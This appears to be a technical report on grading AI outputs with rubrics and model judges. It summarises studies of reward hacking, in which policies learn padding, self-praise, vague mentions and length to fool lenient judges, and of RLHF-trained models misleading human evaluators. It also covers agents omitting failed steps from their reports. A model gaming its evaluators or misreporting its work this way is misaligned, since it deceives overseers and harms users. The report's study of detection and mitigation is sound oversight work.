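Security is harder to test than ordinary correctness because an attacker chooses the inputs. A bug that affects 1 random input in 10,000 may hardly matter in a photo filter, but an attacker who finds such a bug in a login page can trigger it every time. Passing many random tests is therefore weak evidence that code is secure.

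Programs can check parts of the item, such as whether the code crashes or makes memory errors, without knowing the correct output. Wu and colleagues describe a tool that looked only for these two problems and rejected 321 of 427 patches that researchers had labeled as incorrect. A weaker judge can also decide narrower items, such as "Every database query passes user input as a separate parameter". Meeting this item prevents one common kind of attack but doesn't show that the code is secure.

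A judge can check whether an agent followed the project's rules against a record of the agent's actions. If the rules forbid changing a certain folder, a program can search the record for changes to it. Checking other rules requires a judge that can read a long record accurately. As with the benchmark logs, the record should come from the system that ran the agent, not from the agent's own summary.

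### Testing the migration script

Item 6 of the database rubric requires the script to pass the supplied tests. The evaluator should restore the original test files, run them on a separate machine and check that none were skipped. A weaker judge can then read the result, however capable the policy is. Hidden tests with different orders and customers would show whether the script works only on the supplied examples.

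Item 7 requires the script never to lose data while other programs are changing orders. A program can detect a loss by comparing the two databases order by order after a trial migration. Triggering a loss is harder, because it may require two programs to change the same order within a few milliseconds of each other.

If the evaluator runs 500 trial migrations with writes at random times and finds no losses, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that the chance of a loss is below about 0.6% per migration. This limit applies only to the traffic in the trials, and the company's real traffic may be heavier. A weaker judge can use the result to verify the item "The script lost no orders in 500 trial migrations", but it doesn't settle item 7.

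Item 7 therefore still needs an engineer who understands concurrent writes. The engineer can start by checking what happens to an order that changes after the script copies it but before the company switches to the new database.

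## Tone, completeness and overall quality

The rubric items "The tone is neutral", "Nothing important is missing" and "The best option is recommended" look similar because each is short and an experienced reader could answer it with a yes or no.

The evidence for tone is in the text, and the standard is how readers react to it. An evaluator can collect those reactions and adjust a weak judge to match them. Completeness depends on what the text leaves out, so the judge has to know what it should include. Overall quality depends on whether the work is new, important or right for its purpose, and experts can disagree about that even after reading it carefully.

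### Calibrating a judge of tone to readers

The agreement between people limits how well any judge can score on tone. Suppose two people label reports as neutral or not and agree 80% of the time. If each independently matches the majority view of all readers with probability a, they agree when both match it or both miss it:

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.8

This gives a ≈ 0.89, so a judge that always gave the majority view would agree with any one person only 89% of the time. A judge no better than a typical reader would agree 80% of the time. An evaluator who hasn't measured agreement between people can't tell whether 80% is a bad result.

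Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of agreement in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*. They gave models the same tasks with and without an assigned role, such as cardiologist. A large model judged the responses by answering lists of yes-or-no questions, and three people answered the same questions about 100 pairs of responses. The table gives the range of Cohen's kappa between the judge and each person.

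| Criterion | Kappa between the judge and each person |
|---|---|
| Reflects the assigned persona | 0.77–0.83 |
| Shows expert depth | 0.76–0.78 |
| Follows a complete procedure | 0.73–0.78 |
| Makes correct claims about the subject | 0.69–0.80 |
| Adds no unsupported specifics | 0.49–0.63 |
| Keeps to earlier decisions in the conversation | 0.43–0.57 |
| Uses a suitable register | 0.36–0.54 |
| Keeps a consistent style | 0.06–0.51 |

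Across all criteria, kappa was 0.62 between human raters and 0.60 to 0.70 between the raters and the judge. The raters also agreed only weakly with one another about register and consistent style, so the judge may not be the cause of the low figures there. Persona probably did well because everyone knew from the assigned role what to look for, although it was one of the harder kinds of item for three of the four judges in *RUBRICEVAL*.

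Criteria are also easier to verify when they name a specific fault. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge and six people decided whether responses contained a particular rubric violation. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, and the people agreed with one another 88.9% of the time. By contrast, *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) had people rate practice conversations between medical trainees and patients for naturalness, fluency and coherence. The correlation between two people's ratings was between −0.13 and 0.13, which is practically no agreement. The exact figures mean little because there were only 12 conversations, but labels this inconsistent can't be used to calibrate a judge.

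Some disagreement comes from criteria that are left undefined or defined differently. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) looked at three papers that tested model judges on SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings. SummEval's annotators rated fluency by whether individual sentences were grammatical and well written. One paper gave its judge that definition, one wrote its own, and one gave none. The judges in the last two papers could disagree with the human ratings simply because they were rating something else.

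Even with a clear definition, judges differ in strictness. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese essays from 0 to 1,000. The models' scores correlated similarly with the human scores (0.47 to 0.56), but their averages ranged from 30 points above the human average to 189 below it. Correlation can't detect this difference because it doesn't change if a judge subtracts 100 points from every essay.

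The simplest correction is to measure a judge's average error on some human-scored essays and subtract it from all its scores. Using ten such essays reduced the typical error from 191 points to 167, and using 100 reduced it to 160. Most of the error remained because the judges also disagreed with people about which essays were better.

That remaining error matters if a score decides a yes-or-no item. At a pass mark of 600, the strictest of the cheap judges wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After calibration with 100 essays, it wrongly failed 10% and wrongly passed 16%, so it still got about a quarter of them wrong.

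A calibrated judge can also change when its vendor updates it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did. An evaluator who switched versions without checking would have thought the writing had become much worse. Sunkavalli estimates that rescoring 20 fixed essays would usually have caught four of the five version changes in the study.

### How one impression affects several verdicts

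A reader who likes a report's tone may also give it too much credit for accuracy. Psychologists call this the *halo effect* and have studied it in human raters since 1920. Rao and Callison-Burch cite this research as a reason to have judges decide one criterion at a time.

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, found signs of something similar in four model judges. The judges compared answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict. Most pairs of criteria had a correlation above 0.93. Good answers are often good in several ways, but more complete answers are usually less concise, so correlations this high suggest that the judges weren't really separating the criteria.

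The judges' overall verdicts did not closely follow their criterion scores either. Those scores left 26% of the variation in overall verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and about 90% for DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning. This is a little puzzling, because a single strong impression should also predict the overall verdict. Some of the unexplained variation may be noise, and all four judges are now old models.

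It is also unclear whether models show a stronger halo effect than people. Sunkavalli measured the effect by how closely each rater's scores on different criteria moved together after allowing for the real quality of the essays. On two sets of English essays, no model showed a stronger halo than the more susceptible of two trained human raters. An earlier comparison in the same study had suggested that models were worse, but it used different essays for models and people, so Sunkavalli considers the question open. Scoring each criterion in a separate call roughly halved the effect for a group of cheap judges.

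Judging each rubric item in a separate call also stops the other items from influencing the verdict. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), Qwen3-32B judged health conversations with separate calls and with a joint call. The two methods gave the same verdict on 89% of items, but matched on every item in only 36% of conversations. Random variation doesn't explain the differences, since repeated runs of the same call agreed at least 98% of the time.

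Even with one item per call, the judge reads the whole report, so a confident or hesitant tone may affect its verdict on any item. An evaluator can test for this by rewriting some reports in a different tone without changing any facts, figures or recommendations. Someone should check that only the tone changed. If the judge then changes its verdicts on citations or latency figures, tone is affecting its verdicts on items unrelated to tone.

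### Why judges miss what a report leaves out

"Mentions the backup procedure" is easy to check because the judge only has to look for one specified item. To check "Omits nothing important", the judge must first work out everything important that the report should contain.

*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models 15 words and a simple rule, such as "contains a double letter". Qwen2.5-72B had an F1 score of 0.77 when it judged the words one at a time, but only 0.48 when it had to list all the words that fit. The model was given every word, so the lower score wasn't due to a failure to generate candidates.

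Reasoning before answering nearly solved this problem for stronger models. GPT-5.1's score for listing the words rose from 0.67 to 0.98. But in this test a model can apply the rule to each word in turn, and no such rule exists for listing the important risks in a database migration.

The researchers also tested models as reviewers, which is closer to what a judge does. They either added two wrong words to lists of synonyms or removed two right ones, then asked the models to correct the lists.

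| Reviewer | Wrong words caught | Missing words restored | Unsupported words added to each complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71% | 10% | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86% | 15% | 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 86% | 38% | 5.5 |

The largest model restored more of the missing words, but it also added far more words to lists that were already complete. Some of those additions may be synonyms, since the reference dictionary is incomplete.

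The test with rules and visible words avoids that problem. There, GPT-5.1 restored 64% of the missing words, but it also added words to 54% of the complete lists. This difference could be due to chance. It did better with wrong words, catching 94% of them, but it also removed something from 64% of the correct lists.

A reviewer can check each word on a list, but has to think of a missing word to notice that it was left out. The same is true of a judge looking for missing risks, even if it could assess any single risk perfectly. Asking the same model repeatedly doesn't solve this. When the researchers combined ten lists from one model, the result contained at most 55% of the right words.

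A judge of completeness can fail by accepting nearly every report or by finding something missing in nearly every one, so a test of the judge needs both complete and incomplete reports.

Length can make an answer look complete. In the study by Ji and colleagues, giving Qwen models a role raised their scores for following a complete procedure by 0.69 on a scale from 1 to 5. Among pairs of answers of similar length, the gain was only 0.23. The longer answers may have contained more of the necessary steps, but training on scores like these could teach a policy to add material even when that makes its answers less accurate.

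The rubric can also be incomplete. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026), a study of rubrics for legal work, points out that a judge can't apply a criterion that isn't in its rubric. If a rubric has 20 items but leaves out the most important one, even a perfect judge can give full marks to a report with a serious gap.

Some omissions are easier to find because there is a record of what happened. Suppose a coding agent can't find a file it needs and finishes the job without it. A report that leaves this out may look more complete than an honest one because it mentions no gaps. A judge that sees only the report has no sign of a problem. With a log of the agent's actions, even a weak judge can look for failed steps and check whether the report mentions them.

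### Whether judging quality is easier than producing it

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rubric Curriculum RL* that recognizing a good story takes less ability than writing one, because a writer has to search through an enormous number of possible stories while a judge only has to compare the ones it receives. If they are right, a weaker judge could be useful for creative work.

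Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, wrote several stories for each prompt, compared them in pairs and chose the best. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time. The advantage grew as the models had more stories to choose from, and was larger for Qwen3-8B.

This result doesn't show that judging is easier than writing, because choosing among several stories beats taking one at random as long as the choices are slightly better than chance. The models' choices could also match GPT-5.2's preferences without matching those of human readers.

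The researchers got better evidence by training Qwen3-4B on comparisons made by a frozen copy of the original model. People preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time. By the end of training, the judge was therefore weaker than the policy at writing stories, yet its comparisons had still been useful. However, it always compared two stories by the same policy, whereas a rubric item such as "The story is original" requires judging one story on its own.

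### When experts disagree about what is good

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) are more pessimistic about research. They call a task "fuzzy" if it has no clear criteria for success and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Writing is fuzzy, but they consider it easy to supervise because people can judge it reliably. They are concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about the safety of a future AI system.

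The usual remedy is to split a difficult question into easier ones. The researchers reply that some of the smaller questions will still be matters of judgment. For example, someone must decide how well the results of an experiment on a specially built test model apply to the system a company plans to release. A wrong decision could invalidate every conclusion that depends on the experiment.

The answers are also hard to combine because they may all depend on one false assumption, just as ten websites can repeat one press release. The researchers accept that splitting a question still helps if each part is easier than the whole, but they don't know how often this is true in AI safety research.

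These two papers are compatible. A story that readers enjoy has done most of what its author wanted, but a research conclusion or business recommendation can convince readers and still be wrong. Researchers can correct mistakes over time by trying again, and a company can learn from choosing the wrong database, but the evaluator has to grade the report before then.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied what judges do when criteria favor different answers in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*. In one example, one travel answer gives two options and mentions the cost, while another briefly recommends a single option. Each passes two of the rubric's four criteria. Since the rubric doesn't weight the criteria, it doesn't determine which answer is better.

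Six open models were given the exact result on each criterion, so they didn't have to judge any text. They were instructed not to name a winner when criteria conflicted and not to count which answer had won more criteria. They still named a winner in 9% to 81% of the conflicts. Whenever a model's choice stayed the same after the answers switched places, it had picked the answer that won more criteria.

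Three models with reasoning turned on almost never made this mistake, but reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. When GPT-6.1-sol read the answers themselves without being told how to weigh the criteria, it didn't state the trade-off behind its verdict in 29.8% of 400 cases. A user would see an ordinary verdict and might think it followed from the rubric.

People also disagree about the individual criteria. The researchers looked at comparisons in which one answer scored at least as well as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. A person's overall preference conflicted with this ranking only 0.6% of the time when the ranking used their own scores, but 28.8% of the time when it used the average of other people's scores. This supports Bowkis and colleagues' argument that dividing a judgment into parts doesn't necessarily remove the disagreement.

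*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) raises a related problem with words such as "novel". If a judge must answer yes or no in a borderline case, it decides according to its own values, and the evaluator never learns that the case was borderline. Allowing the judge to answer "unclear" would show the evaluator which definitions need work and which cases need human review.

### Judges that prefer their own output

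Model judges tend to favor their own output, according to *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*. The same concern applies when the judge comes from the policy's model family, because it may share the policy's style and blind spots.

A judge may score its own work higher because it is biased or because the work is better. To tell which, an evaluator needs faulty outputs from the judge's own model family and from people, with gold labels. Suppose a judge rejects 40 of 50 faulty human reports but only 25 of 50 faulty reports from its own family. Its true negative rate (TNR) is 80% on the human reports and 50% on its own family's. If the faults are equally serious and visible, the judge is probably favoring its own family.

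Judges from other companies can show which results depend on the choice of judge. Ji and colleagues used them on 200 pairs of responses because their main judge, a Qwen model, had also written the responses. All four judges found that a role made answers look more expert and more complete. But the Qwen and Gemini judges found that it made claims about the subject slightly more accurate, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 found the opposite. The Qwen judge had agreed well with people on that criterion, so a judge that agrees well with people can still reach a different conclusion from another judge. The test can't measure self-preference directly, since the same model wrote both responses in each pair.

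### Tone, omissions and the recommendation in the database report

Item 3 of the example rubric requires a neutral tone. The company can define this as "The report uses no promotional language about any database" and have several employees label a sample of passages. If the judge agrees with the employees about as well as they agree with one another, it is good enough for this item. The evaluator should keep the labeled passages and retest the judge on them whenever its version changes.

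A report can pass this item and still favor one vendor, for example by describing a competitor's outages in detail and leaving out the preferred vendor's. As policies learn to avoid obvious sales language, tone scores will rise whether or not the reports become fairer.

Item 9 requires the report to include every important risk. Part of this is easy to check with the right records. Suppose one database crashed during the benchmarks because of a missing configuration file, and the report ranks it last without explaining why. A judge with the server logs can find the crash and see that the report doesn't mention it.

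For other risks, the company's engineers should write their own list before they read the report, so that the report doesn't influence it. A weaker judge can then check whether the report covers each risk on the list. Risks that the engineers missed still don't affect the score, so a better policy gets no credit for identifying one.

Item 10 requires the report to recommend the best option. If one database is faster and another is cheaper, the best option depends on how much the company is willing to pay for speed. A weaker judge can check whether the report states this trade-off, but it shouldn't make the choice for the company.

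The engineers and managers who will use the database can compare two reports without knowing who wrote them. If three of five prefer the first report, the evaluator should record that split instead of turning it into a gold label. The judge's own verdict on item 10 is most misleading after the policy improves, because the judge may accept better-written recommendations more often even if the company is no more likely to get the right database.

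## What happens when the judge's verdicts are used as a training reward

Using a judge's verdicts as a training reward changes which mistakes the policy makes. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common training method, the policy writes several responses to each prompt, often 16. The judge scores them against the rubric, and training makes responses like the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the judge wrongly marks a rubric item as met, training reinforces whatever misled the judge.

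An error rate measured before training can therefore become badly wrong even if the judge never changes. Suppose a policy can fail an item either by leaving the subject out, which the judge detects 95% of the time, or by mentioning it vaguely, which the judge detects 10% of the time. If 10% of the failures are vague before training, the judge's TNR is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 10%, or 86.5%. If training raises the vague share to 80%, the TNR falls to 27%.

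This is a form of *reward hacking*, in which a policy raises its training score without improving at what the score should measure. A judge can also miss more errors because a new policy is stronger, but here the judge's mistakes determine what the policy learns.

### Comparing the training judge with stronger judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the results but did not influence training.

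Every 25 training steps, the researchers collected responses to 300 test prompts in each field. They looked at the items that the training judge accepted now but had not accepted at the previous check, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly accepted items that all three panel judges reject / weight of all newly accepted items

| Training judge | Field | Agreement with the panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
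|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92% | Stayed at 15–21% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92% | Stayed at 19–28% |

Training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge helped at first. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 25% to a peak of 38% at step 250, then slipped to 36% by step 450, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising. The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, where the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and fell to 27.7% by step 450. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the HealthBench score reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

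The exploitation rate probably includes some items that the judge newly accepted by chance, and these make up a larger share of new acceptances once real improvement stops. But the rate leaves out errors that only one or two panel judges noticed. The decline on HealthBench doesn't depend on this rate, so it is good evidence that the later training did harm.

GPT-4o-mini would have passed an ordinary test of a judge before the policy was trained. In 10.3% of its verdicts in medicine, it accepted an item that the panel rejected. If the untrained policy met about 30% of the items, as the panel's scores suggest, the judge's TNR was about 85%, well above the 60% suggested earlier as a threshold for grading. A judge good enough to compare finished policies may therefore still be a poor source of training reward.

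The difference between the two judges also looked small when Mahmoud and colleagues compared them with human experts. On a measure that gives passes and failures equal weight, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science, and GPT-OSS-120B scored about 80 in both. The panel's members scored between 79.4 and 81.3, so the panel was not clearly better than the stronger training judge. However, the experts had labeled responses by older models, so this test provides little evidence about responses that training has adapted to a judge.

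Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence with newer policies. They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, grade responses to questions outside the training set. For the 8-billion-parameter policy in medicine, GPT-4o-mini's score rose to 72%, while Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. In science, Sonnet's score fell from 67.5% to about 46% by step 600. If Sonnet were just stricter by a fixed amount, the two scores would have risen and fallen together.

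When the two judges disagreed, GPT-4o-mini was nearly always the more lenient. At step 600 in medicine, it accepted 41.5% of the items while Sonnet rejected them, and the reverse happened for 2.5%. Measured against Sonnet's verdicts, GPT-4o-mini had a true positive rate of 95% and a true negative rate of 19% in medicine, and a true negative rate of 20% in science. Its medical score was already 29 points above Sonnet's at the start of training, and the gap grew to 44 points.

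### Which failures the judge accepts

Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 items that a training judge had accepted and the whole panel had rejected. They used models to explain and sort the errors, so the percentages are approximate:

- *Partly met items* (36%). The item has several requirements and the response meets only some. For example, it asks for three examples with an explanation of each, and the response lists examples without explaining them.
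- *Unstated content* (35%). The judge gives credit for something the response never says. For example, the item requires a recommendation and the reason for it, and the response gives only the recommendation.
- *Loose matching* (29%). The judge accepts a related idea in place of the required one.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives an example of loose matching. A heart patient asks how often to have checkups and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response says only that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge accepts this as meeting the requirement.

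GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The errors are therefore probably common to many model judges. Splitting compound items should prevent many errors of the first kind.

Fan and Yoon also tested whether a judge's acceptance depended on the required content. They had GPT-5.5 edit 1,000 responses that had received credit for an item during training, deleting everything that met the item but leaving generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still accepted the item 82.0% of the time, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted the generic statements instead, GPT-4o-mini kept 93.1% of its acceptances and GPT-5.4-mini kept 95.0%. Some of the first set of edits may have left traces of the required content, but this is unlikely to explain most of the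 acceptances that remained after them.

Many of these items belong to the Reading class, which is usually the safest for a weaker judge. They can stop being verifiable during training, because the policy learns to write text that resembles what the item requires.

The policies did worst on items that required thinking about the particular question. At the end of training in Yang and colleagues' ordinary runs, Sonnet accepted 31% of the items about a patient's context, compared with 50% of clinical items overall. In science, it accepted 42% of the items asking for a comparison and 60% of those asking for an example. GPT-4o-mini accepted nearly 90% of all items in both fields, so it must have accepted many of the failures. Late in training, the responses relied on repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science response hit the length limit.

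### When the judge is accurate but the rubric rewards padding

A more accurate judge doesn't prevent reward hacking if the rubric leaves out part of what matters. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a rubric that covers only whether a response names the capital of France, so a response that names Paris but places it in Asia gets full marks.

Mahmoud and colleagues saw this happen in the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained policy's response on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubrics, the same three models preferred the untrained policy's response on 78.4%. They also rated both policies from 1 to 7:

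| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The instructions may have exaggerated the decline, because the panel had to mark a long response with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. On HealthBench prompts, the overall rating fell by only about a quarter of a point, though factual correctness and conciseness still declined.

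Much of the change is due to the rubrics themselves. The next table shows how much weight each kind of item had and how much of that weight the policy earned.

| Kind of item | Share of rubric weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| Lists several things | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| States a particular fact | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
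| Includes safety advice | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Has a suitable style | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Contains no errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Avoids something forbidden | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |

The first five kinds of item, which reward a response for containing something, make up 90% of the weight. A policy can meet more of these items by writing more, and the average response grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Longer responses also contained more false claims, but the items that penalize errors have little weight.

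A drawback of rewriting rubric items to include their own answers is that a rubric made up entirely of such items rewards the policy for mentioning everything that might be on the list.

An evaluator can look for gaps in a rubric before training. In *Rubric Armor*, one model writes a bad response that passes every item, another confirms that it is bad, and a third revises the rubric so that the response fails. After up to seven rounds, the revised rubrics were right about which of two responses was better 77.1% of the time, up from 70.1% for the originals. The number of items hardly changed, so the improvement came from better items. Policies trained on the revised rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods. The process can still miss errors that the second model can't recognize.

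### How easy items make up for a missed important one

Adding up the points can also favor a response that replaces essential advice with routine tips. Suppose a medical rubric gives 5 points for telling the user to call an ambulance and 2 points for each of several routine tips. Replacing the ambulance advice with three more tips raises the response's score by one point.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how edits to an untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases changed the reward. Naming an extra item from the rubric without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points. An evaluator can run this test on any rubric before spending money on training.

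After Qwen3-4B was trained on the rubrics, its HealthBench score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate physician-written items about whether the response made the right decision for the user fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' items, one of which required that the referral to a doctor not be buried in text.

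To test whether adding up points caused the loss, the researchers kept every item word for word but grouped the items and gave credit for a group only if the response met all of its items. The score on the physicians' items rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. Making the responses 42% shorter left the score almost the same as before grouping, at 27.1, so length alone was not the cause. A version with rewritten groups and explicit reasons to fail each one reached 36.8. This was still far below the untrained model's score, partly because the policy could still offset a failed group by passing others.

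The effect depends heavily on the subject. A similar score for appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and other writing. The researchers don't know why it rose.

The results also show how uncertain a comparison without a rubric can be. In medicine, both judges preferred the untrained model's answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro in 66% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 94%. In science, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred them in 1% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 90%. An evaluator who used only one of these judges could have concluded that the science policy was better or worse than the untrained model, depending on the judge.

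### How soon a policy exploits a known bias

In ordinary training, it is hard to know which of a judge's biases the policy is exploiting, or when it began doing so. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by creating the bias themselves, adding 0.5 to the normal rubric score whenever a response had a chosen feature, such as praise for its own quality. They trained Qwen3-4B on this total and tracked the normal score separately. The table shows the training step at which reward hacking began.

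| Feature that earned the bonus | Instruction following | Medical conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Particular words | 116 | 91 |
| Phrases of blessing | Did not occur | 68 |
| Self-praise | 478 | 460 |
| A particular format | 301 | Did not occur |

Reward hacking started later when the exploited feature was less common in good responses than in bad ones early in training, most clearly with self-praise. This pattern is plausible but not established, since only six runs showed reward hacking. Once hacking began, the feature usually became at least 40% more common within 100 steps. The format spread more slowly, probably because the small policy had trouble producing it.

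A developer who checked the self-praise runs at step 400 would have found nothing wrong. By the end of training, the medical policy's HealthBench score had fallen from 42.8 to 36.1, while a policy trained without the bonus scored 47.4. A rare bias can therefore seriously harm a policy if training lasts long enough. However, real biases are less regular than these, and a bonus of 0.5 is large.

### Stopping in time and varying the reward

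Much of the harm in these studies came late in training, so stopping at the right point would help. The training judge's score can't show when to stop, since it was still at or near its highest at the end of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. The simplest solution is to have a stronger judge grade a sample every 20 or 25 steps and keep the version of the policy that it scored highest.

Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no second judge. They have the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then compare the probabilities it assigns to those responses with and without the rubric. The difference shrinks as the policy learns to write such responses without seeing the rubric. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the difference reached its minimum within 100 training steps of the peak in the panel's score. The signal can help a developer decide when to stop training, but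 it doesn't identify which rubric items the judge has stopped verifying.

Another option is to search the training records. Wang and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late responses, looks for a feature that has become common, and estimates when it began to spread. They gave the agent the combined scores but not the separate bonus. Across the six runs, the best version's estimates were off by an average of 20 steps.

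In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues ignore a random 30–50% of the rubric items at each training step, so a trick that satisfies one item no longer earns a reward every time. All responses to the same prompt are still scored on the same items, which keeps the comparison between them fair. With half of the items dropped, the largest policy's average score from Sonnet late in training was 7.0 points higher in science and 2.0 points higher in medicine. The highest score during training hardly changed in medicine, so the method mainly slowed the later decline there.

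The smaller improvements may be due to chance. For the 4-billion-parameter policy in medicine, one run with half the items dropped beat the ordinary run by 3.0 points, but a second run with the same settings did no better than the ordinary one. The science result is more convincing because the improvement was larger and appeared at every policy size.

Near-duplicate items weaken the method because dropping half of the items at random removes both items in a pair only about a quarter of the time. Dropping similar items together raised Sonnet's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

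Dropping items improves the policy without making the judge much better at catching errors. In medicine, after ordinary training, GPT-4o-mini accepted 81% of the items that Sonnet rejected. After training with half the items dropped, it accepted 79%. In science, the figures were 80% and 74%. An evaluator still can't trust the training judge's final score.

### Whether the results apply to a weaker judge

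None of these experiments clearly tests a weaker judge in this report's sense. The policies had between 1.7 and 32 billion parameters, and GPT-4o-mini was probably better at medical questions than most of the policies trained on its verdicts. It is weak mainly compared with the judges that checked those verdicts. In the experiment with added bonuses, the judge had 27 billion parameters and the policy had 4 billion.

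The results show that reward hacking can occur even when the judge is at least as capable as the policy. A judge that is worse at the task would probably miss more errors from the start, giving training more mistakes to reinforce, but how much worse the outcome would be is unknown. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points, as it had with the 7-billion-parameter policy. This suggests that the policy's size matters little within this range, but a policy far more capable than its judge could behave differently.

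### Training on human approval

People can also become worse at catching a policy's errors after it trains for their approval. The best-known evidence is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a policy on the scores of a model that predicts which answers people prefer. In the study, people judged whether the policy's answers to programming problems and questions about long stories were correct, with 3 to 10 minutes for each answer. They judged answers from both before and after the policy's training.

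Training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1% on the stories and 18.3% on the programs, so people's true negative rate (TNR) fell.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the original study's code and cast doubt on how much of the misleading behavior came from RLHF itself. The policy had seen only a small part of each story, which made 86–88% of the questions impossible to answer. The model that scored the answers had not seen the story at all. About 30% of the programming problems were also cut short. The original researchers said the limited information was deliberate, since real evaluators can't always read everything.

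Chandna and colleagues reran one story experiment with a newer policy and complete stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, but the reward hacking did not return. The missing text therefore explains why the policy couldn't learn to answer correctly, but it may not fully explain the original result. They did not repeat the part with human judges. They accept that training on human approval can give a policy an incentive to mislead.

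The original figures are therefore weak evidence about well-run RLHF, but the experiment is still relevant to rubric items that the judge needs a source to check. If the judge doesn't have the source, training can reward invented answers that sound right.

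## Bringing an item within the judge's reach

If a judge fails the tests on an item, the evaluator can still try to make the item verifiable. The remedies that take the least effort are rewriting the item so that it contains its own answer, asking about one item per call, and having a program run the code or check the proof. Other remedies take more effort, and each works only for some kinds of item.

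### Giving the judge a correct answer

A judge with a reference answer doesn't have to solve the problem itself. Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues measured how much this helps in *No Free Labels* (2025). Finance professionals wrote 160 questions with fully worked answers, on topics such as how a lease affects a company's accounts. The researchers added 40 math and reasoning questions from MT-Bench and corrected their reference answers. Six models answered all 200 questions, and people marked each answer right or wrong. Five of the models then judged the answers.

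The table gives each judge's agreement with the human verdicts, measured by Cohen's kappa. It separates questions the judge itself had answered correctly from those it had not.

| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: human reference | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: its own answer as reference | Could not answer: human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
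| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
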